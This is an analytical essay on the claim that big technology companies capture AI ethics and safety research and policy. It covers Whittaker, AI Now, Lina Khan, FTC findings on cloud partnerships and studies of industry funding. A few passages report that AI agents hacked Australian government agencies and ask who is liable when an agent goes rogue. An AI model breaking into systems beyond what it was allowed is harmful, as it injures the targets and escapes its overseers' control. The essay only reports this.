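# The corporate-capture critique of AI ethics and AI safety

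## What capture means, and Whittaker's case about AI research

The corporate-capture critique of AI ethics and AI safety is the argument that large technology companies shape the research and policy that should keep them in check, in ways that preserve their power. Its best-known proponents are Meredith Whittaker, who once ran a research group at Google and is now president of the messaging service Signal; the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded; and Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. AI Now uses "Big Tech" for Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The critique combines two claims, that company money and access distort research, and that the safety rules companies ask for protect them from rivals and from stricter rules.

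### Regulatory capture, academic capture and ethics washing

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. The usual starting point is the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. He thought any industry with enough political power will try to use the state to keep new rivals out. His examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

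Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A later assessment in ProMarket calls his "as a rule" an overclaim. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, set out in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is easier to defend. A rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, because they can afford drug trials or bank paperwork more easily than small firms can.

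Academic capture applies the same idea to universities. Researchers come to depend on an industry for money, equipment, data or jobs, and their questions or findings shift towards its interests, even if nobody falsifies anything. *Capital and CHI* (Gilbert, 2025) gives an example from the study of how people use computers. Research on whether better design can reduce online misinformation may be sound, but it may also make governments less likely to regulate the platforms. Ethics washing is the use of ethics principles, boards or research to look responsible and delay binding rules.

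These charges apply to both AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics deals with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. AI safety aims to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of human control as AI grows more capable. Researchers in the two fields often disagree about priorities. According to Public Seminar (2024), ideas about AI ending human civilisation have gained a lot of support in Silicon Valley, while most AI ethics researchers worry more about near-term risks to society and jobs. Critics of capture still treat the fields alike, because the same few companies fund both, own the systems that both need to examine, and can cite either as proof of good behaviour. Safety research is arguably more exposed to capture, since it concerns the most capable models, which outsiders often cannot study closely without the maker's cooperation.

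### Ochigame's earlier charge

Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published by The Intercept in 2019, made the charge two years before Whittaker's essay. Ochigame had spent fourteen months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab.

The essay sorts the possible rules for a technology by how much they would cut into profits. A government can pass no law and leave companies to their voluntary principles, pass a moderate law that asks for technical adjustments such as tests for bias, or restrict or ban the technology. Ochigame argues that companies will accept voluntary principles or a moderate law but will fight a ban, and that talk of "ethical AI" suits them because it replaces the question of whether to use a system with the question of how to adjust it. In 2019, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition,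 while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with bias tests.

The most concrete evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded it in 2016, and it took in academic and non-profit members. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of risk-scoring algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such tools at all. The draft treated the problems with the tools as technical, and Ito complained privately that the partnership would "water down" what his lab tried to say. The final statement did concede that many experts opposed detaining anyone on a score alone, without a hearing.

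This insider's testimony, supported by emails, is good evidence that a company-founded body softened a conclusion, but weaker evidence of motive. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* is more cautious, saying that enthusiasm and funding for ethics principles may have coincided with fear of regulation, though it is hard to be certain. Ochigame also allows that people inside the system could be sincere. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had long cared about discriminatory advertising. She told Ochigame that Microsoft managers encouraged her to work on it because the firm was building an advertising system and wanted it free of regulatory problems.

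### The argument of *The Steep Cost of Capture*

Whittaker founded Google's Open Research Group, and in 2017 she and Kate Crawford set up AI Now at New York University, as the ACLU of Florida recounts. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she turns from Ochigame's subject, the uses of ethics talk, to the material conditions of research.

Whittaker begins by arguing that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power held by a few large companies, and owed little to new science. In a thread quoted in the blog post *the NYT AI explainer misses the point*, she dates deep learning techniques to the 1980s and says that what was new in 2012 was the concentration of resources under tech companies' control.

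Whittaker's account fits the years after 2012 much better than 2012 itself, when the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the deep learning boom. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces AlexNet to a University of Toronto team, which trained it on ImageNet, a collection of images that another academic, Fei-Fei Li, had assembled at some strain to her research budget. Shah (2025), in a reader's commentary also titled *The steep cost of capture*, objects that the fact that old methods keep improving with more computing was itself a valuable discovery. Both objections have force, but they barely weaken the rest of Whittaker's argument, because researchers depend on companies due to what research costs now, regardless of who had the first idea.

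The next step in Whittaker's argument is that academics depend on technology companies. In an undated online thread, she writes that academics who want to work on large-scale AI must either pay a retail price for access that none of them can afford, or get it cheaply or free through a joint appointment or a job at the company. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a summary of the 2021 essay, lists other ties she points to, including industry-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness". Prestige also encourages this dependence. A comment to the US government that Whittaker co-signed for the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) describes how computer scientists came to call work "cutting edge" when it used expensive industry computing and data.

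Shah asks where OpenAI fits in. It is the company most people associate with language models, yet it was a newcomer, and Anthropic and Mistral followed it. This is a fair objection to an account that includes only established monopolists, but Shah grants that researchers depend just as much on industry's goodwill when new companies enter the field.

Whittaker argues that this dependence leaves tech firms "startlingly well positioned" to shape what people do and do not know about AI and the business behind it. Being well positioned only means having the ability, but she also argues that the firms use it. Under growing pressure from regulators, she writes, the industry promotes favourable narratives and sidelines its critics. (About a year earlier, Google had dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru, who criticised its work on large language models.) In her view, policymakers and the communities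 that AI affects therefore lose independent knowledge just when they need it.

### Why public money might not free researchers

The National AI Research Resource was a US plan for shared computing and data, based on the idea that the government could buy computing power for researchers who lack it. The 2021 comment asked the government to reconsider the plan.

Part of the comment's objection is that the government would end up renting computing from the large platforms, because no institution independent of them could build enough in the short or medium term. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, Whittaker called the result "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". John Etchemendy of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, one of the plan's leading advocates, had already agreed in part. He told *Science* that a public supercomputer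 centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would be out of date within a few years.

The rest of the objection would apply even if the government got a good price. The companies' clouds come with tools and working environments that define how people do AI research, even for an academic with a free account. The plan also assumed that AI research means large models and large datasets, but lawyers, anthropologists and historians who study AI's effects on people don't need them.

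Members of the same Stanford institute proposed in The Hill buying commercial cloud credits at first and building public computing for the long term. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* likewise recommends giving academics the means to take part in frontier research. Whittaker's side overstates its case in one respect, since the US government already runs large supercomputers at its national laboratories, although the machines alone do not replace the companies' software. Public money would also close one channel of influence, because a researcher who pays with a federal grant does not need the company's favour, and the company cannot reward a friendly project with free credits. Her points about tools and methods and about what counts as AI research still hold.

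The National Science Foundation announced a pilot in early 2024, but AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical when she spoke to Marketplace for *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). Whittaker goes further in her own thread and doubts that the technology will ever justify its cost. That doubt has become less convincing as the models have improved. The argument about dependence doesn't rely on it, and becomes stronger as the models become more useful.

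### The Cold War parallel

Whittaker compares corporate influence over AI research to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. The military also funded early AI research. John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford began in 1963 with support from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* recounts. In Whittaker's account, the military chose research topics, but its influence also served "to punish whistleblowers, chill dissent, and incentivize complacency" about inflated claims, in a passage that Shah quotes.

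The record partly supports her. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* describes how the Nixon administration dismantled the presidential science advisory system after some top scientists publicly turned away from it during the Vietnam War. In 1987 the physicist Richard Ruquist left a contractor on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, so that he could criticise the programme in public. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job* that he thought he might be the first to leave the defence establishment for that reason. He resigned before he spoke, so his case shows a chilling effect rather than punishment. University staff sometimes had more freedom to criticise. FoundSF's *UC Berkeley* describes a faculty committee that publicised the University of California's failure to oversee the weapons laboratories it ran.

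Punishment may not have been the main mechanism. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, which describes experts who advised the government and argued for arms control in public while working privately for weapons-makers. They gained money and influence from doing both. Arms control was the safety field of its day, so this pattern is closer to the worry about AI safety than the treatment of whistleblowers is.

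The analogy is limited because companies differ from the Pentagon in several ways. A company can hire its critics at almost any price. Schneier writes in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years, and no government pay scale comes near that. A company also often owns what the researcher wants to study and can end access at will. And because it sells to the public, a finding of harm can drive customers away.

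The Pentagon could classify results, revoke security clearances and seek criminal charges against people who disclosed secrets. A company can enforce contracts and sue over trade secrets, which is unpleasant but milder. AI companies also compete for staff, and a researcher who falls out with all of them can seek funding from a foundation. Biometric Update reports that Gebru's institute started with $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford and other foundations.

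Democratic control is probably the most important difference between military and corporate funding. Congress could change what the military paid for, and did so in 1969, when an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield tightened the requirement that defence-funded research justify its military relevance. Ties between the Pentagon and the universities weakened in those years, and Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* quotes a defence official who by 1980 was describing the work of repairing them. No elected body votes on Google's research budget. The analogy therefore overstates the companies' power to coerce and understates how hard it is for the public to redirect their money.

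It may also make influence look too one-sided. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of the Pentagon's recent calls for AI research, finds "mutual enlistment", in which military priorities shape what academics propose and the technologies academics promise shape those priorities in turn. Companies and computer scientists probably influence each other in a similar way, and many of the scientists wanted bigger models anyway.

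### Dependence, bias and punishment

Whittaker's argument combines claims about dependence, bias in what researchers study, and the punishment of critics. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for the others.

Dependence is the easiest to establish. Records of grants, joint appointments and computing credits would largely settle it, but they wouldn't show whether dependence affects the content of the research. An astronomer depends on whoever owns the telescope, but that alone is no reason to think her results are wrong.

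Showing that company money biases research requires comparing researchers who have it with researchers who don't, on the same question, or comparing the same researchers before and after they take it. Even then, the comparison can miss questions that nobody asks. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate research favours alignment and testing before release over problems such as bias in systems already in use, but this does not prove that university research has the same priorities.

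Evidence that companies punish researchers for criticism comes from individual cases: who made the decision, what reason they gave, and what the documents show. A few solid cases prove that punishment happens, but not how often. A shortage of cases could mean either that companies tolerate criticism or that researchers have learnt to avoid criticising them.

In practice, one claim can also hold without the other. According to Ochigame, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had partly funded AI Now, and a Microsoft grant had launched Data & Society. In 2021 the two institutes jointly opposed a computing plan that Microsoft and Google were among the loudest in supporting, so past company money did not buy agreement in that case. Conversely, a young computer scientist with no company grant may still choose questions that companies like, because her field considers those questions cutting edge.

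## AI Now and Lina Khan on concentrated power

Whittaker's 2021 essay dealt with research, and two years later AI Now applied much the same reasoning to the whole AI industry. In *Confronting tech power*, Kak and Myers West (2023) argue that the core problem with AI is the concentration of economic and political power in the tech industry, above all in Big Tech. Amba Kak leads AI Now with Myers West, and Whittaker contributed research and editing to the report.

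All three had recently worked for Lina Khan. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, announced that they would join an informal group advising it on AI. ChatGPT came out during their last month there. AI Now and Khan agree on most of what follows, but they formed these views partly while working together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

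### Three advantages, and start-ups as "barnacles"

Kak and Myers West think Big Tech dominates AI because of data, compute and geopolitics. Companies that observe people's behaviour most widely have an edge in building AI products for consumers, and they buy other companies to extend that edge. They also own most of the compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. And governments increasingly treat these companies as strategic assets in a race with China, and so think policy should boost them and never restrain them.

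In their view, start-ups do little to change this. They call them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because start-ups rent servers from the large companies and usually compete to be bought by one. The large companies can also cut them off. They write that Microsoft had threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers developing potential rivals to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They count OpenAI as being on Microsoft's side because Microsoft had invested in it.

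This argument rests mostly on cost. Kak and Myers West cite an estimate that Google spent $20 million on computing to train PaLM, a language model from 2022, and conclude that only the richest companies can keep up. They don't expect cheaper computing to help much, since the incumbents would keep their head start in experience and staff.

### How weak rules displace strong ones

Kak and Myers West also think, as Ochigame had argued, that companies weaken policy by backing a milder rule when they face a ban. Washington State eventually passed a facial recognition law with Microsoft's support. It required audits and consultation, while many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology.

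The case shows that a company can prefer a weak law to a strong one and help get it passed, but without evidence of how legislators meant to vote, it doesn't establish that the campaigners would otherwise have won their ban.

Kak and Myers West also cite Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit how other companies track people across the web. They argue that it would have weakened Google's rivals in advertising while Google went on collecting data directly. The UK's competition authority investigated but agreed to stop after Google offered voluntary commitments. Critics now suspect that AI companies' safety proposals would also hold back rivals more than the companies proposing them.

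Arguments about protecting small developers can also shield large companies from regulation. In September 2022 ten industry associations opposed any legal liability for the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's planned AI Act, arguing mainly that it would hurt open-source development. Kak and Myers West reply that a few very well-funded companies, rather than lone volunteers, make most general-purpose models.

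### The dispute over audits

Their most contested chapter is about audits. Companies run first-party audits on their own systems, contractors run second-party audits, and journalists or researchers who have no contract with the company run third-party audits. By 2023 audits were central to several US bills and to the EU's Digital Services Act. Kak and Myers West want to "displace audits as the primary policy response to harmful AI".

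They object partly that nobody has settled what an auditor should look for. The Digital Services Act asks large platforms to check for "systemic risks", which leaves the auditor free to choose the least embarrassing ones. The consultancy Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse. An audit also tends to measure how well a system performs, which leaves out Ochigame's question of whether to use it at all.

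Audits also shift the work onto people with few resources. A law that gives researchers access to company data works only if enough researchers have the time and skill to use it, and the company still decides who counts as a researcher. In August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Kak and Myers West prefer inspections in which a regulator tests whether a company has broken a specific law, as Australia's competition authority did with the travel website Trivago.

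Industry's enthusiasm makes them more suspicious. Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and others had launched tools for checking their own systems. At a 2022 congressional hearing, a US Chamber of Commerce vice president called prescriptive regulation premature and praised the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Other researchers had already defended independent audits on different terms. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns against treating audits as a "magic incantation", but concludes that outsiders play a critical role and that governments should design institutions to support them, modeled on audit schemes in other industries. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) similarly argues that Europe's AI Act fails to create a real audit ecosystem, which would need audits by researchers and civil society alongside companies' internal checks.

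The two sides are closer than the chapter's title, "Moving beyond audits", suggests. Kak and Myers West say that third-party audits such as Gender Shades, a study of bias in facial analysis, and ProPublica's investigation of risk scores in criminal justice were pivotal in building campaigns against harmful AI. They also want legal protection for researchers who do such work. The two sides disagree about whether a legal duty to audit would lead to stricter rules or replace them. The audits Kak and Myers West praise helped campaigners to demand more, which counts against their fear that audits replace stronger measures. Their warning is more convincing when a company pays for the audit and helps to set its scope.

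The same proposal has since spread to AI safety. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Most of the contributors come from universities and research groups, but some are from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company. Firms of this kind could gain business from compulsory audits. That doesn't make the case for audits wrong, but it is a reason to care who writes the standards. Kak and Myers West had warned in 2023 that an audit economy was growing without agreed standards.

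### Proof before release

Instead of audits, Kak and Myers West would ban some uses of AI, such as software that claims to read workers' emotions, and make companies prove that other products are fit for release. They compare this requirement to the rules for food and medicine, and for finance, where repeated crises led to a consensus that firms must show they are limiting harm.

Many AI safety advocates also want the developer to carry the burden of proof, and they make the same comparison with medicines. The two groups differ over what the company has to prove. AI Now focuses on discrimination, surveillance and breaches of existing law. Safety advocates add weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and often want checks before a company uses a model internally as well as before it sells one. Either version needs somebody competent to examine the company's evidence, so independent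 testing would still have a role, in support of a rule.

Kak and Myers West didn't present this as common ground. They complained that the excitement of early 2023 was drawing energy towards "far-off hypotheticals". They cited that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments as an example of anxiety that makes the technology look more important than it is. By October 2026, one of these hypotheticals was in the news. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed two hacks of Australian government agencies, the first by one of its AI agents, which are systems that act on their own.

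AI Now still focuses on concentrated power but has adjusted how it treats safety risks. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that the debate about AI should be about power rather than progress. According to summaries on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, its staff responded to the events of autumn 2026 by discussing specific safety failures and methods. Research scientist Boyan Milanov blamed the companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice. Chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. This position is more careful than the one AI Now took in 2023, because it accepts that AI systems can cause serious accidents and disputes only the most extreme forecasts.

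The institute has also turned to public campaigning. On 19 October 2026, it held the People's AI Assembly in New York with More Perfect Union, a media organisation. The crowd cheered Khan, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke about holding AI companies to account and backed a wider moratorium on data centres.

### Khan on gatekeepers

Khan approaches the same concentration as a competition lawyer. In a May 2023 essay, summarised by Fortune (2023), she warned that AI's rapid growth might overwhelmingly benefit a handful of powerful companies. In a talk at Stanford that November, described in SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*, she told the industry that AI has "no exemption" from existing antitrust law. She worried that companies that control cloud services and chips would charge start-ups excessive prices or make coercive demands. By February 2024, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan*,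 she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon required cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for investing in start-ups.

Khan explained the reasoning most fully to the economist Paul Krugman in *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026). AI is built in layers: chips, cloud computing, models and, finally, applications. Nothing about models or applications makes monopoly inevitable, but a company that controls a bottleneck in one layer can favour its own products in the next. Google, for example, has used Chrome and its search engine to promote its AI services.

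Khan also sees a conflict of interest when a company sells computing and has a stake in AI models, because it may not want models to use less computing. She thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek exposed this problem when it matched the sophistication of American models far more efficiently. Her point is plausible but weaker when chips are scarce, because a cloud company that already turns customers away could serve more of them if models needed less computing.

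### What the FTC found in the partnerships

In January 2024 Khan's agency used its power to demand internal documents from companies. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what staff learnt about three partnerships, with these publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
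| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

When a cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer often promises to spend a large part of the investment on that company's cloud. A September 2023 contract committed Anthropic to spending $4 billion with Amazon over five years. One cloud company noted internally that such a deal carried limited risk, because it could resell or use any infrastructure it built for its partner.

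FTC staff also found terms that favour the investor. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model launched on its partner's cloud. Investors learn a lot about the developers' technology and plans. In a post about the findings, the FTC reported that one investor called this information a "multi-year crystal ball". Switching cloud providers is slow and expensive. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies made their first deal in 2019.

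Other start-ups may have suffered. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. This is good evidence that chips were scarce, but not that the company held them back to protect its partner.

These documents support Khan's description of the deals better than her conclusion about their effects. FTC staff studied only five companies and say they did not analyse the effect on competition or whether anyone had broken the law. Khan was firmer in the FTC press release, where she said the findings shed light on how partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

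All five commissioners voted to publish the report. But in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, advised readers to skip the part on possible consequences or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought AI might be the biggest challenge to Big Tech since those companies became dominant, but he also wanted the agency to stop them from controlling AI developers to weaken that challenge. The UK's competition authority had meanwhile opened and closed inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic.

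### Khan on dangerous products

In September 2026, while AI companies, politicians and critics argued about new rules, Khan said that much of the necessary law already exists. Wright (2026) reports in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* that she wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for "creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted, or defective products".

Khan relied in part on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision about a company that sold sweets to children with an element of lottery. The Court held that a practice can be unfair competition, even if it is not a crime, when rivals must either adopt it despite feeling morally bound not to or lose business. She would apply this to AI companies that behave dangerously while knowing that they may push their rivals to do the same.

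The precedent fits the companies' own explanation of why they race, and their public warnings could help a prosecutor show that they knew the danger. But the sweet maker's wrongdoing was easy to see. A regulator bringing a similar case against an AI company would first have to say which missing test or safeguard made its conduct unfair, and experts still argue about that.

On 4 October she broadened the argument in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026). After dismissing a voluntary accord that AI executives had signed at the White House, she called self-regulation by big tech companies a "proven failure" and cited Meta's concealment of evidence that its products harmed children. She listed product liability, consumer protection, cybersecurity and public nuisance among the laws that already apply. Asked whether a company is liable for an agent it never meant to go rogue, she said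 that a pattern of dangerous behaviour without full safeguards raises serious questions, and compared it with FTC cases over poor cybersecurity.

This approach needs no new agency that the companies could capture, and no special permission for them to coordinate. But it depends on someone enforcing the law, and Khan doubts that the current FTC will. She told ABC to treat reports of its investigation into OpenAI with "a huge grain of salt", because its chair takes direction from President Trump. Private lawsuits are still an option, and some are under way.

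The penalties may also be too weak. Khan conceded to Axios in 2024 that companies can treat FTC fines as a cost of doing business. Most liability comes after the harm, which helps little if the harm is very large or the company can't pay for it. She seems to accept that existing law is not enough, since ABC News quotes her calling on Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power.

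### The premises in 2026

The prediction about start-ups has failed for the two that mattered most, OpenAI and Anthropic. They now lead the field alongside Google, and no larger company has bought either of them. This outcome was not certain, since the FTC's documents show that at least some of the companies recognised that a cloud partner might acquire its developer. According to public reporting cited by FTC staff, Amazon and Google hold only non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024.

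Kak and Myers West were closer to right about smaller companies, though larger ones usually did not formally buy them. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon made deals to hire the leaders of Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, respectively. Such deals can remove a competitor almost as effectively as buying it.

The leading AI developers still need enormous amounts of computing and capital, and large companies supply much of both, so this part of the 2023 argument has held up well. The $20 million that Kak and Myers West quoted for training one model is tiny compared with the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend on cloud services. OpenAI has since added other cloud suppliers, which makes it less dependent on Microsoft, but it still needs suppliers of that size. Some of the bottleneck also lies outside the five companies that AI Now defines as Big Tech, since Khan names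 the chip designer Nvidia, which is not one of them, as a core gatekeeper.

The claim about data has proved the least accurate. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all built leading models without owning a dominant search engine, online shop or social network. Records of consumer behaviour were evidently not necessary for this, though they may still help a company sell or personalise a product.

China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now trail the best American ones by only months. They give customers an alternative and limit what the leading companies can charge. Khan sees open models as a chance for more competition, and Alvaro Bedoya, another former FTC commissioner, speaks of the threat they pose to the AI companies. Open models do less to loosen control of computing, since a business that switches to a free Chinese model may still rent servers from Amazon.

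By contrast, geopolitical favour has probably grown. In October 2026 Trump announced a task force to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence". Khan told Krugman that the biggest companies might use their access to the White House to get rules that favour them over start-ups.

The market for models is more competitive than AI Now predicted, but a few companies still control the supply of computing power. Kak and Myers West's claim, "There is no AI without Big Tech", is too strong. More accurately, few companies can build a leading model without money or computing power from a very large company.

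Their claim that AI doesn't work as advertised is outdated. They wrote that across hiring, healthcare, education and other fields "the technology doesn't work as claimed", and stressed how often large language models failed to give meaningful answers. The best models now do difficult technical work, and the agents that broke into government systems caused alarm because they were so capable. The claim may still be true of a particular hiring or credit-scoring tool, but that requires evidence about that tool.

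Most of the policy argument doesn't depend on the claim that AI products are overhyped. As with Whittaker's point about dependence, control of computing matters more if the products are valuable, and a capable system gives a regulator more reason to demand proof before release. Discrimination and surveillance don't depend on the technology failing either, since facial recognition that works perfectly is better at tracking people. But exaggerated advertising no longer supports the view that severe risks are a distraction. In 2023 a sceptic could dismiss warnings about dangerous AI as another way of boasting about the product. Companies may still gain from giving such warnings, but whether they do is a separate question from whether the warnings are true.

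## Whether company money and access bend research

Khan's lawsuits and AI Now's demand for proof before release would both need evidence about AI systems from people the companies don't influence. Several groups of researchers have tried to count such people. They have fairly good figures on who pays whom, but much less evidence that the money changes what researchers conclude.

### Who pays AI researchers

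Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from fourteen technology companies, including Nvidia, IBM, Huawei and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 33 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015, of whom 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. The number rose to 32 (97%) when they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs.

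The 97% counts an internship long ago the same as a large current grant, so it is less informative than it looks. The 58% of ethics researchers with company money matches the share among all AI professors with known funding at the four universities, which was 48 of 83. The companies were paying AI researchers in general, and these numbers are no evidence that they singled out the ones who study ethics.

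The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954, as the public learnt of the link between smoking and lung cancer, tobacco companies promised to support independent research and set up a body to fund it. By 1986 the body boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work that had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous.

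Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies' money could work similarly, but they don't claim that the companies intend this. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, but nobody has obtained comparable files on technology companies' grants. Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that harm from smoking is much easier to prove than harm from an algorithm. The comparison is still useful because it shows how a funder can distort a field just by choosing which topics to fund, even if the research it pays for is sound.

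Companies also employ the researchers and build the models. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "notable" models instead and puts industry's share at over 90%. The movement of researchers into industry may have started to reverse, however. According to an online summary of the full report, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates took jobs at universities.

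*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines the effects of company money on FAccT, the leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Large technology companies sponsor the conference and employ many of its organisers. The paper's main example is a 2021 audit of Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid the university team, which agreed to test only the criteria the company gave it. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

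In return, the team saw source code that outsiders never see. The team's answers may well be accurate, but the company chose the questions, which is the danger Kak and Myers West saw in paid audits. The FAccT conference (2023) listed Young and colleagues' critique among the scholarship it examined when it reviewed its sponsorship policy.

### What companies and universities study

If company influence narrows research, company papers should differ from university papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. The researchers used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject.

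After dividing credit for joint work, Strauss and colleagues counted 78 citations per company paper and 22 per university paper. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. This lead gives companies a lot of influence over what the field treats as important, but it doesn't show bias, since people naturally cite the makers of the models they use.

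The result quoted most often for the capture argument is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses of AI after release, such as in medicine and finance, or with problems such as persuasion and misinformation. But the figure for university papers was 6%. At that rate, company researchers would have published about 93 such papers over five years instead of 67.

The overall figures also hide differences between subjects. Dividing Strauss and colleagues' counts by each group's total output gives these shares:

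| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Companies publish relatively little on misinformation, as the capture argument predicts. But the share of their papers that covers their products' mistakes is twice the share at universities. Such mistakes are embarrassing and also bad for business. Safety and reliability as a whole makes up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

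A defender of the capture argument could reply that academics neglect the same subjects because companies have influenced them too, through grants and ideas of what counts as cutting edge. That may be true, but then comparing the two groups can't test the argument, because any gap between them would fit it. A simpler explanation is that companies hold the records of how people use their products, so academics often can't study these subjects even if they want to. Strauss and colleagues also consider whether the neglect stems from many safety researchers' belief that the worst dangers come from the model itself.

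The researchers found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they could miss a study of emotional dependence on chatbots that used none of their terms. They also sorted papers by the authors' employers, so a professor with a large Google grant counts as a university researcher. This could make the two groups look more alike than they would if sorted by funding.

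Strauss and colleagues found that only academics now give attention to bias in language models, which may be the study's best evidence for the capture argument. This finding concerns which topics researchers study, and it doesn't show that company researchers reach false conclusions.

### Google and its ethics team

Direct evidence of suppression comes from Google. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its ethical AI team, and in 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research* (Hassanpour, Nguyen et al., 2021) reports that Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google's name from it. She asked for a discussion, and in December Google announced her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Google later said the paper fell short of its standards. In February 2021 it also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its code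 of conduct and security rules.

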